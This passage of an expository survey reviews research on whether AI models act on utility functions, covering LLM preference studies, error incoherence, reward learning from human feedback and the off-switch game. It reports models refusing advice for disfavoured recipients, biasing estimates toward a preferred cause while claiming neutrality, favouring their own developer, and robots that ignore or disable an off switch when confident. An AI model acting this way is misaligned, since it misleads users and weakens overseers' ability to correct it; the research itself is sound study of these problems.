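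Larger utility gaps did not help either, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays. Some readers suggested that the models knew the sponsor was fictional. In his post *Do LLMs have desires*, Ackerman answers that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning, and that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change their work. But training against harmful requests could make a model write badly about a cause it thinks is invented, which weakens his second point.

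The results for harmful outcomes also limit the conclusion. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, such as research on biological weapons, and did not place them on the fitted scale. If a model ranks such causes far below everything else, its dislike of them does affect its work. Ackerman saw a hint of the same effect among the policies, where models seemed to write worse for those they ranked lowest. The experiment is good evidence that differences between ordinary outcomes do not motivate these models, but it leaves open whether a sufficiently objectionable outcome demotivates them.

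The study also covers only writing. Ackerman had first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, but urging the models to try harder did not raise their scores, apparently because they already perform as well as they can on such tests. He and Zhou also left out the most capable models to save money.

### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five frontier models from two unnamed companies. The researchers, mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had each model compare 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and rank half of them directly. The rankings from the two methods agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

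In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to donate to. The advice matched the model's own preferences almost perfectly (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). This is a modest test of whether preferences affect behavior, because "Which should I give to?" is nearly the same question as "Which do you prefer?", and the prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. The refusals are stronger evidence. All five models refused to give advice more often when the question involved recipients they liked less, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

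Slama and colleagues then gave the models a reading test of yes-or-no questions, telling them that correct answers would win money for a named recipient. Two models scored slightly higher for recipients they preferred. One of these models' accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipient to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427. A third model tended to score lower for recipients it preferred, and two showed no relationship. The researchers found no effect in any model on longer tasks that required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems, but they tried only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

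The researchers offer two explanations. Training to be helpful may override a model's preferences when it is given a task, so the preferences could resurface where that training is weaker. Or the preferences may be associations picked up from text, which produce a consistent ranking but have little influence on what the model does. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the study provides little evidence about what a model would do if it had time to plan.

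### Making models do the task they choose

The preferences in those experiments were about events in the outside world. Preferences about the work itself seem to have more effect. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to start the one they chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as alphabetizing 20 words or 40. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing words or converting temperatures, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when both kinds of task required the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

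In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. For the rest, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every category of Quora question. The models also avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. When two questions would otherwise have been equally likely to be chosen, models chose the one with a strongly unwelcome answer about 14% of the time.

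A third experiment used work tasks from 44 occupations. Models favoured professional and technical work and avoided real estate. Wang and colleagues argue that developers did not intend many of these preferences, since companies want models that will do tedious work. But the researchers had no access to models from before the later stages of training, so they could not trace where the preferences came from. The leisure result may also partly reflect writing style, because a language model wrote the leisure questions and models generally preferred well-written questions.

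On the Quora questions, more capable models made fewer circular choices (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycles), which extends what Mazeika and colleagues found for hypothetical outcomes. When the researchers removed models that heavily favoured options in one position, the trend stayed nearly as strong for the Quora questions but mostly disappeared for the work tasks.

Similarly, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the more motivation a model reported for one task over another, the more often it chose and carried out that task in a separate session. Ackerman suggests that a model's rating of how much it wants to do a task may instead be a prediction of how well it will do the task. His own experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

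Preferences estimated from one kind of choice can also be poor predictors of another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to direct questions to predict how the models would play the last round of several games, when they no longer had to plan ahead. The predicted outcomes differed from the actual ones, most consistently in how much money the model earned for itself.

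### Values that bend an answer

The best evidence that models' values affect their conduct comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models for estimates that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate figure but also mentioned a bet with a friend, in which an estimate on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. The threshold was the median of the model's own estimates without the bet, so a model unaffected by the bet should land on the good side half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed there about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%.

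In one run, the good cause would benefit from the bet only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave a figure below 40 million. The model first estimated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until the estimate fell to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that the bet would not influence it. Alibaba's Qwen models more often wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

Other tests used more ordinary requests. Claude models gave a lower chance that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, their developer, than when the user named another company. OpenAI's models did not favor OpenAI in this way, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. When a user asked for a random choice between two leisure activities, several models more often picked the one they had said they preferred in a separate conversation.

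These results are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. In the giraffe test, the model's answer directly decides where the money goes, and the model needs only to slightly change a few uncertain assumptions. In the writing competition, the model would have to improve a whole essay, and the outcome depends on judges. The giraffe test also contrasts "good" with "bad", a much cruder distinction than a fitted scale of hundreds of outcomes. The bias did not seem to grow with the stakes. It was at or near its highest when the only consequence of an estimate on the wrong side was that the user and the friend had to run 200 metres naked. However, an exploratory test by Betley and colleagues conflicts with the writing experiment. They found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This finding would need replication at a larger scale before it could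 outweigh 8,400 comparisons that showed no effect.

A model's preference ranking often carries over to its other choices and to the advice it gives, and it can bias the model's judgements where the model has discretion. It has much less effect on how well the model does its work.

### Whether models fail in a consistent direction

An agent with the wrong utility function should err in the same direction each time, so researchers can also look for goals in a model's failures. The idea of measuring this grew out of a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher now at Anthropic. He asked one group of experts to rank AI models, people, animals and organisations by intelligence, and others to rank them by how coherently they behave. The experts judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent. The survey measures opinion, and its questions mixed up different ideas of coherence.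 For example, a large company with many unrelated projects does not seem to maximise one fixed utility function, but it need not be undermining itself.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far the individual answers scatter around that average. The average squared error is the sum of the squared bias and the variance, and

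error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose that the right answer to a question is 10 and that each of four models answers it four times.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| B | 11, 11, 15, 15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| C | 9, 9, 13, 13 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| D | 9, 9, 11, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

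Model A makes the same mistake every time, as an agent with a wrong goal might. Model D is right on average, and its errors are random. It is also the most accurate of the four, so a high figure doesn't mean a model makes many errors.

Hägele and colleagues used a probabilistic version of this split for multiple-choice questions. For programming tasks, they recorded which automated tests the model's code passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

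Their clearest result is that more of a model's error came from variance on questions where it reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers compared runs of the same question that were longer than the model's median with runs that were shorter. The longer runs had higher error incoherence, although their accuracy was about the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and it lowered incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

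The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though these results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (inconsistency).

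Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If Model C gave the average of four independent answers, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error incoherence from 80% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for an agent whose actions cannot be undone.

They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the AI to have. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

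### The dispute over the measure

The LessWrong writer RobertM objected to this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He pointed out that error incoherence differs from incoherence in the usual sense. A model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would score near 100% incoherent even if it hardly ever failed, while a broken program that always gives the same wrong answer would score zero. The measure is also independent of the four axioms. A model that reliably chooses A over B, B over C and C over A has circular preferences but no variance.

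RobertM's other main objection is that a consistent error need not come from a goal. A small network that keeps missing the lowest point of a function lacks skill, as does a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a physics question. The tests also wouldn't catch a model that behaved well while researchers were watching in order to pursue its own aims later. He thought the paper gave too much weight to the few cases in which larger models did worse.

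The question, rather than the model, may explain why answers vary more in longer runs than in shorter ones, even when the runs address the same question. A long argument can make several answers look plausible, while a short one may do so for only one. Any model's answers would then vary more in longer runs.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments on RobertM's post that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. He agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. Hägele and colleagues then revised their summary to refer to "error incoherence" and to describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. They still defend the measure, arguing that a model scheming for an outcome its developers didn't want would fail in a consistent direction, which would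 show up as bias. If most of a powerful model's errors are variance, it is less likely to pursue the same wrong outcome from one run to the next.

That argument works only for tests in which a wrong goal would change the answer. A model with a hidden aim has no reason to get a chemistry question wrong. The finding about length is useful to anyone who relies on long automated tasks, but it is weak evidence about goals. The giraffe estimates are better suited to the question, and their errors were mostly in one direction. Hägele and colleagues also make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, where they expect bias to dominate as models improve. Christiano's argument about models that learn to cheat for high scores concerns this kind of training.

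### Whether trained character carries over

If one set of values drove everything a model does, changing those values should change its behaviour everywhere. Developers try to make such changes when they train a model's character, and Anthropic has published evidence for and against this prediction.

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported in "Teaching Claude Why" that some training does carry over to different tasks. Working with older Claude models, they trained one to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Its own misconduct in a test built from fictional dilemmas then fell almost to zero, though advising someone else is a very different task. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why, also improved behaviour, as did training on stories about AIs that act well. Training on cases that resembled the test improved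 the score on that test but made no difference in separate audits.

Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Kutasov and colleagues looked for training methods whose effects carry over to other situations, and found some, while Lindsey described what usually happens. They agree that a model can learn to behave well in one kind of situation without learning a value that it applies in others. This fits poorly with the view that current models act on a single utility function, and it means that a good result on one test is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Broad values may still be possible, since the training on advice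 apparently produced something like them.

### What would count as a utility function at work

The useful test is whether utilities measured in one setting predict, without further adjustment, what the model will do in a different one. A close fit to a model's choices is not enough, as Zhou and Ackerman's experiment shows. A utility function that someone constructs after watching the model is not enough either, since one exists for any behaviour.

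Measured preferences can yield exact predictions about what a model will do. Suppose a model's choices between lotteries imply that, compared with nothing happening, it values outcome A twice as much as outcome B. Suppose it also dislikes sorting words, in proportion to the number of words. If it will sort up to 50 words to bring about B, it should sort up to 100 to bring about A. If it stops at 50 for both, the utilities inferred from the lotteries don't predict how much work it will do. This test requires the model to believe that the outcome depends on the sorting, which is hard to arrange and harder to verify.

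Researchers could also alter a model's internal activity, from which Mazeika and colleagues found they could read its fitted utilities. If this raised the utility of an outcome, and the model then chose the outcome more often, recommended it to users and worked harder for it, the utilities would be a cause of its behaviour. Slama and colleagues propose such experiments because their own results are only correlations. Another test would be to block the model's usual way of reaching an outcome. An agent that acts on a utility function should look for a different route, while one that has only learned a habit may stop.

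Whether measured preferences predict what a model does could depend on the kind of preference. Preferences about tasks are the most likely to, because Wang and colleagues found them in all 20 models when the model had to do the task it chose. They did not measure how much a model would give up to avoid a tedious task, or whether it would do the task badly if it had no choice.

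## Learning a utility function from human choices

A machine meant to act on people's preferences needs a way to find out what they are. Hardly anyone could write down their own utility function, so engineers estimate it from the person's choices. The estimate depends on an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. If that assumption is wrong, the machine ends up with the wrong goal.

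### From comparisons to a reward model

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into a useful assistant. It has three steps.

1. The language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called an annotator, picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
2. Developers train another network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that explains the choices.
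3. They train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Step 2 uses the logit choice rule, with the scores as utilities, but multiplies the gap between two scores by a number β, which measures how reliably annotators pick the answer with the higher reward. Developers usually give β one fixed value for all annotators and comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If β is 1 and the reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 2, it predicts that an annotator will pick A only 27% of the time. If she does pick A, training raises A's score and lowers B's. If annotators pick A in three comparisons out of four, the gap settles at about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) in A's favour. The reward model learns from the text of the answers, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

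A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula.

### When no set of scores fits

Suppose annotators prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. As with the company board, this can happen even if every annotator has consistent preferences. To match these choices, the model would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score.

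| Comparison | Annotators | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50% |
| B over C | 67% | 50% |
| C over A | 67% | 50% |

The reward model assigns the three answers the same score. But whichever answer the language model gives, two-thirds of annotators would have preferred a particular one of the other two.

The formula can also go wrong when the preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. If each pair is compared 100 times, A wins 110 comparisons and B wins 144. When every pair is compared equally often, the answer with the most wins always gets the highest score, so the language model learns to give B. The reward model predicts that 63% of annotators would choose B over A, but only 45% do.

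Errors that most people share are another problem, because the formula treats every mistake as random noise. In a problem by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the latter, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A reward model trained on these choices will score the wrong answer higher, and hiring more annotators won't help.

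Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct such errors by giving each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with a 90% chance of being biased gets a β of 0.02, so it hardly affects the scores. A choice with a 10% chance gets 0.98.

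They tested the method on questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated annotators who by default gave the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But the method gives the bias detector much of the annotators' authority. This is reasonable for the Linda problem, which has a right answer. For Allais's lotteries, where people disagree about whether the common choice is a mistake, the detector's designers would have to take a side.

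### Inferring goals from behaviour

People's behaviour also reveals what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and works out how to behave. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish two uses of the inverse method. An engineer who only wants to copy an expert driver can accept any reward function that produces good driving, but one who wants to know what the driver cares about needs a reward function that captures it correctly.

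The algorithm has to assume how the person's behaviour follows from her reward function. The most common assumptions are that she always takes the best action, that she follows the logit choice rule, or that she maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Under all three, her behaviour is optimal, or optimal apart from noise.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They divided a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which contains all her skills and biases and turns any reward function into behaviour. They proved that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, since for any behaviour there is a possible planner that produces it whatever the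 reward.

Consider a beginner at chess who loses nearly every game.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To win | She tries to win but plays badly |
| To lose | She always does what a bad player would do to achieve the opposite of her goal |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | She plans perfectly |
| Nothing | She moves by fixed habit |

All four explanations predict the same moves in every possible position, so watching more games can't show which is correct. The third uses the same trick as Shah's utility function for the twitching robot.

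Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. They measured simplicity as Legg and Hutter did, by the length of the shortest program. Any program that describes the player's goal and planner can also generate her moves, and a few more lines of code turn those moves into the explanation that she wants nothing, or that she wants exactly those moves. These explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few lines, so we can't use simplicity to tell whether she wants to win or to lose. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which such operations are short.

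They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine.

Yet the chess player's friends are sure she wants to win. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and the mistakes they make, and that engineers will have to build some of these assumptions into their algorithms. Asking the player what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour that the algorithm has to interpret.

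*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting from Lieder and Griffiths's idea that people make good use of limited mental resources. An algorithm based on this assumption would reject the planner that works against its own goal and give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas but thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice.

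### How much a wrong assumption matters

No model of human error will be exactly right, so engineers need to know how far a slightly wrong model distorts the learned reward. Some wrong models distort it badly. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who looks only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because she hasn't noticed a better one further away. It found that an algorithm that treats her as rational but noisy will wrongly conclude that the distant reward is not much better. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model of a person's irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

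An algorithm can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this will learn that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, a robot can mistake the best choice a person could make for the worst, and learn the opposite of what she wants.

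Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved both a pessimistic and an optimistic result. When actions can vary continuously, as in steering a car, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the learned reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the algorithm happened to observe, which is unlikely to occur naturally. Under a further condition, they proved that

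expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

where c measures how sharply the probability of her behaviour depends on the reward. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the squared error. The condition roughly requires that an action which has become less attractive as a reward increases does not become more attractive again as it increases further. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, raising the reward for chocolate should never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. In their experiments with simulated biases and with real people playing a lunar landing game, however, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

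Skalse and Abate criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Suppose one reward function gives 0.001 for success and −0.001 for failure, and another gives the reverse. The numbers are nearly the same, but a machine maximising one would do the opposite of a machine maximising the other. Skalse and Abate instead compare how reward functions rank possible courses of action. They reach a much more pessimistic conclusion, proving that very similar behaviour can come from very different rewards, even under the noisy models that engineers commonly use.

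They also proved that even the smallest error about how much a person discounts the future can be serious. Suppose a woman values a reward tomorrow at 90% of the same reward today, and is indifferent to a plan that loses her 900 units of reward today and gains her 1,000 tomorrow. A machine that is given the correct gain of 1,000 but assumes 89% will infer that she loses only 890 today. If it later uses the correct 90%, it will value the plan at 10 instead of 0 and choose it over something worth 5 to her. The error is large because the plan's big loss and big gain nearly cancel out.

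Skalse and Abate report that misjudging β does no harm in the logit model, because it only rescales the rewards. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the logit model also tolerates many other errors, whereas the assumption that people always act optimally tolerates none.

The pessimistic theorems rule out a general guarantee, but they don't imply that typical errors are large. How much an error matters also depends on how the machine uses the reward function. A slightly inaccurate one may be good enough for recommending films, but it is riskier in a system that searches a huge range of actions for the highest score, because the search tends to find actions whose value the reward function overestimates.

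### The off-switch game

Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about human preferences is partly a response to such errors. A machine that allows for error in its estimate has a reason to let people correct it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) works this out in a simple game. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a person. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The robot aims to maximise the person's utility, but it doesn't know U.

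Suppose the plan is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad. The table shows a robot's expected utility from acting and from waiting, at different levels of confidence that the plan is good.

| Robot's confidence | Act at once | Wait, if she is always right | Wait, if she is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

If the person is always right, waiting is never worse than acting, and is better whenever the robot has any doubt. If she is right only 80% of the time, the robot that is 60% confident still waits, but the other two ignore her. In this example, a robot waits only if she is more likely to be right than it is.

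Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed a person who follows the logit choice rule, so she errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

σ² × (her average responsiveness to U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

Her responsiveness is how quickly she becomes more likely to allow the plan as its value to her increases. The robot is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain or when she is more responsive.

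Sometimes a robot should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. But a machine that underestimated an adult's judgement would ignore her for the same reason. Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what she wants, because it would then be too unsure to be useful. The model also leaves out other sources of information about her preferences. If a robot had such sources, it might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

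*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise found that a robot that is too certain of what an irrational person wants has less reason to let her switch it off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this analysis unrealistically assumes the irrational person tries to minimise her own utility. In their version, the robot learns a person's utility from her past choices. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the robot saw 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her utility, as an ordinary neural network does, never deferred to her.

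### Forced choices between incomparable options

Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who is perfectly rational but has preferential gaps. In most training from human feedback, annotators have to pick one of two answers and can't report that they find the two incomparable.

Suppose an annotator cares about both accuracy and kindness. Answer X scores 8 for accuracy and 3 for kindness, and answer Y scores 4 and 7. She has no fixed way to trade one against the other, so each time she chooses, she gives accuracy some weight between 0 and 1 and kindness the rest. She picks X if the weight on accuracy is above 0.5 and Y if it is below. If the weight varies around 0.5 from one occasion to the next, she will pick each answer about half the time. If X were better in both respects, she would pick it every time.

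Benavoli and colleagues proved that, when a learner assumes a single utility function, a person with conflicting values looks much like someone with one set of preferences who makes random errors. The apparent errors are concentrated where her values conflict. A robot that is certain of its estimate will treat these choices as mistakes and, as in the off-switch game, will never defer to her. Giving her the choice might matter most in these cases.

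Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that two options are incomparable and having the robot learn several utility functions at once. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then at least as good as the alternatives on each of her utilities. This does not show that the robot will defer, because it may have no preference between deferring and acting. They tested only simulated choosers, so it remains unclear how much of the disagreement in real feedback comes from incomparable options and how much from carelessness or differences in taste.

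### Preferences as a substitute for values

These assumptions are widespread. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. They also found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 79% neither defined nor described values. Only 29 papers reported how many people had rated the model's answers.

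These figures probably overstate how common utility maximisation is in the field. The researchers looked at papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers on human feedback and assistant models, so they were likely to find more work of the same kind. They also counted any paper whose technical method involved maximising utility, though an engineer can use a reward model without believing that people have utility functions.

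Smart and colleagues also ask whether it is surprising that language models behave as utility theory predicts, since developers train them on its assumptions. This training could also explain the consistent choices that Mazeika and colleagues found, but only partly. A reward model scores answers to prompts, and training on those scores need not produce a consistent ranking of unrelated things such as kayaks and asteroids.

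Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the fullest case against treating values as preferences. One of their objections is that no utility function can represent a preferential gap, in which a person neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Someone might have such a gap when choosing between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

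Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from reasons. A viewer's preference for one film over another doesn't show whether she cares about its artistry or its length, so it is a poor guide to what she would think of a new film. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs the values against one another where she can, and acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete.

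Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add that choices reflect impulses, social pressure and addiction as well as values. A person who spends hours scrolling through social media looks the same in the data whether she values it or can't stop. Economists can exclude choices made under addiction, but they need a further standard to decide which ones to exclude. This objection is strongest for systems that learn from clicks and viewing time, and weaker when annotators judge answers against written guidelines, because the guidelines supply some of the values.

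Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. Engineers would still have to work out how to teach a machine what a good assistant would do. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that richer models of values are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

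The practical defence of reward models is that they don't have to capture human values completely. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues with the heading "No need to solve human values". Burns and colleagues assume that developers can align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid the worst catastrophes without first answering the philosophical questions. Peterson's data on gambles partly support this defence, since expected utility predicted what the majority chose in most cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that reward functions are useful, compact summaries for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. The main disagreement is about general assistants, which face many kinds of task and may have to act where nobody has given feedback.

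### Training without the standard formula

In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which replaces the standard formula with one based on prospect theory. It learns from single answers marked good or bad, which it treats as gains or losses, so it does not need pairs. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, it matched or beat direct preference optimisation. This shows that developers can train a good model without comparisons, but not that prospect theory describes the annotators, because the researchers did not fit its curves to individual people. The method still gives each answer a single implicit reward, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences.

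In the game-based method of *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Rémi Munos and colleagues train a network to compare two answers and predict which one people would prefer. The network doesn't have to score each answer separately, so it can learn that people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They then look for a way of answering that no alternative would beat more than half the time on average. In the two-to-one cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors, because always giving A would lose to C two times in three. In the example where 55% preferred A to each of the others, the solution is always to give A, whereas the standard reward model favoured B.

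In 2024, Yue Wu and colleagues used a related method, self-play preference optimisation, to train a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Its answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, in 28.5% of comparisons after an adjustment for length. The method also did better than repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation on several other tests. However, a small network supplied the preferences used in training, so the result doesn't show that the method captures cycles in what people want.

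Game-based training is most useful when feedback comes from a group, because majority votes produce cyclic preferences more easily than individuals do. The method still needs some way of combining everyone's preferences, and a minority may strongly dislike a solution that wins most comparisons.

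## Building general systems with and without a utility function

Engineers who learn a reward function from people's choices assume that some reward function would capture what those people want. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. He proposed that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, which an agent receives at each step. If he is right, a designer needs only the right reward and a good enough learner.

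### Whether reward can express every goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. They proved that a reward function fits the goal if and only if these preferences satisfy the four axioms and one more, temporal γ-indifference. Under this fifth axiom, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed number γ(t), between 0 and 1. The utility of a history h with t in front of it is then

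u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for step t.

Suppose a robot should return whichever tool it borrowed. Returning a hammer is better than returning a saw if the robot borrowed a hammer, and worse if it borrowed a saw. Multiplying a preference by a number between 0 and 1 can shrink it but never reverse it, so this goal breaks the fifth axiom. The goal can still satisfy the other four axioms, in which case a utility function over whole histories exists. But the reward for returning a hammer then depends on which tool the robot borrowed earlier, so a reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express the goal.

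Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found goals of this kind. One is to always move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. Another is like the task of a robot that alternates between two rooms and can light a red or a blue lamp in each. The robot must use a different colour in each room.

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Acceptable? | Total reward |
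|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b + c |
| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

Here a and b are the rewards for red and blue in room 1, and c and d are the rewards for red and blue in room 2. The first row beats the last only if a is greater than b, and the second row beats the third only if b is greater than a, so no rewards can produce both rankings.

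Designers can often repair such cases by letting the reward depend on more information, here the colour of the last lamp. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a small, fully specified environment, or reports that none exists. They generated random tasks in such environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward.

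Extra memory does not help with goals that break the original four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a limit can break both independence and continuity. A taxi company has such a goal if it wants to maximize average fares while keeping average energy use within a limit.

| Plan | Average fares | Energy use |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | At the limit |
| B | $20 | 2 units over |
| C | $5 | 4 units under |

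Between A and B, the company has to choose A. If the taxi will follow plan C half the time anyway, average fares are $7.50 with A and $12.50 with B, and both combinations stay within the limit. The company now prefers B, although independence requires that mixing in C not change its preference. Limits like this are common in engineering and reasonable to want.

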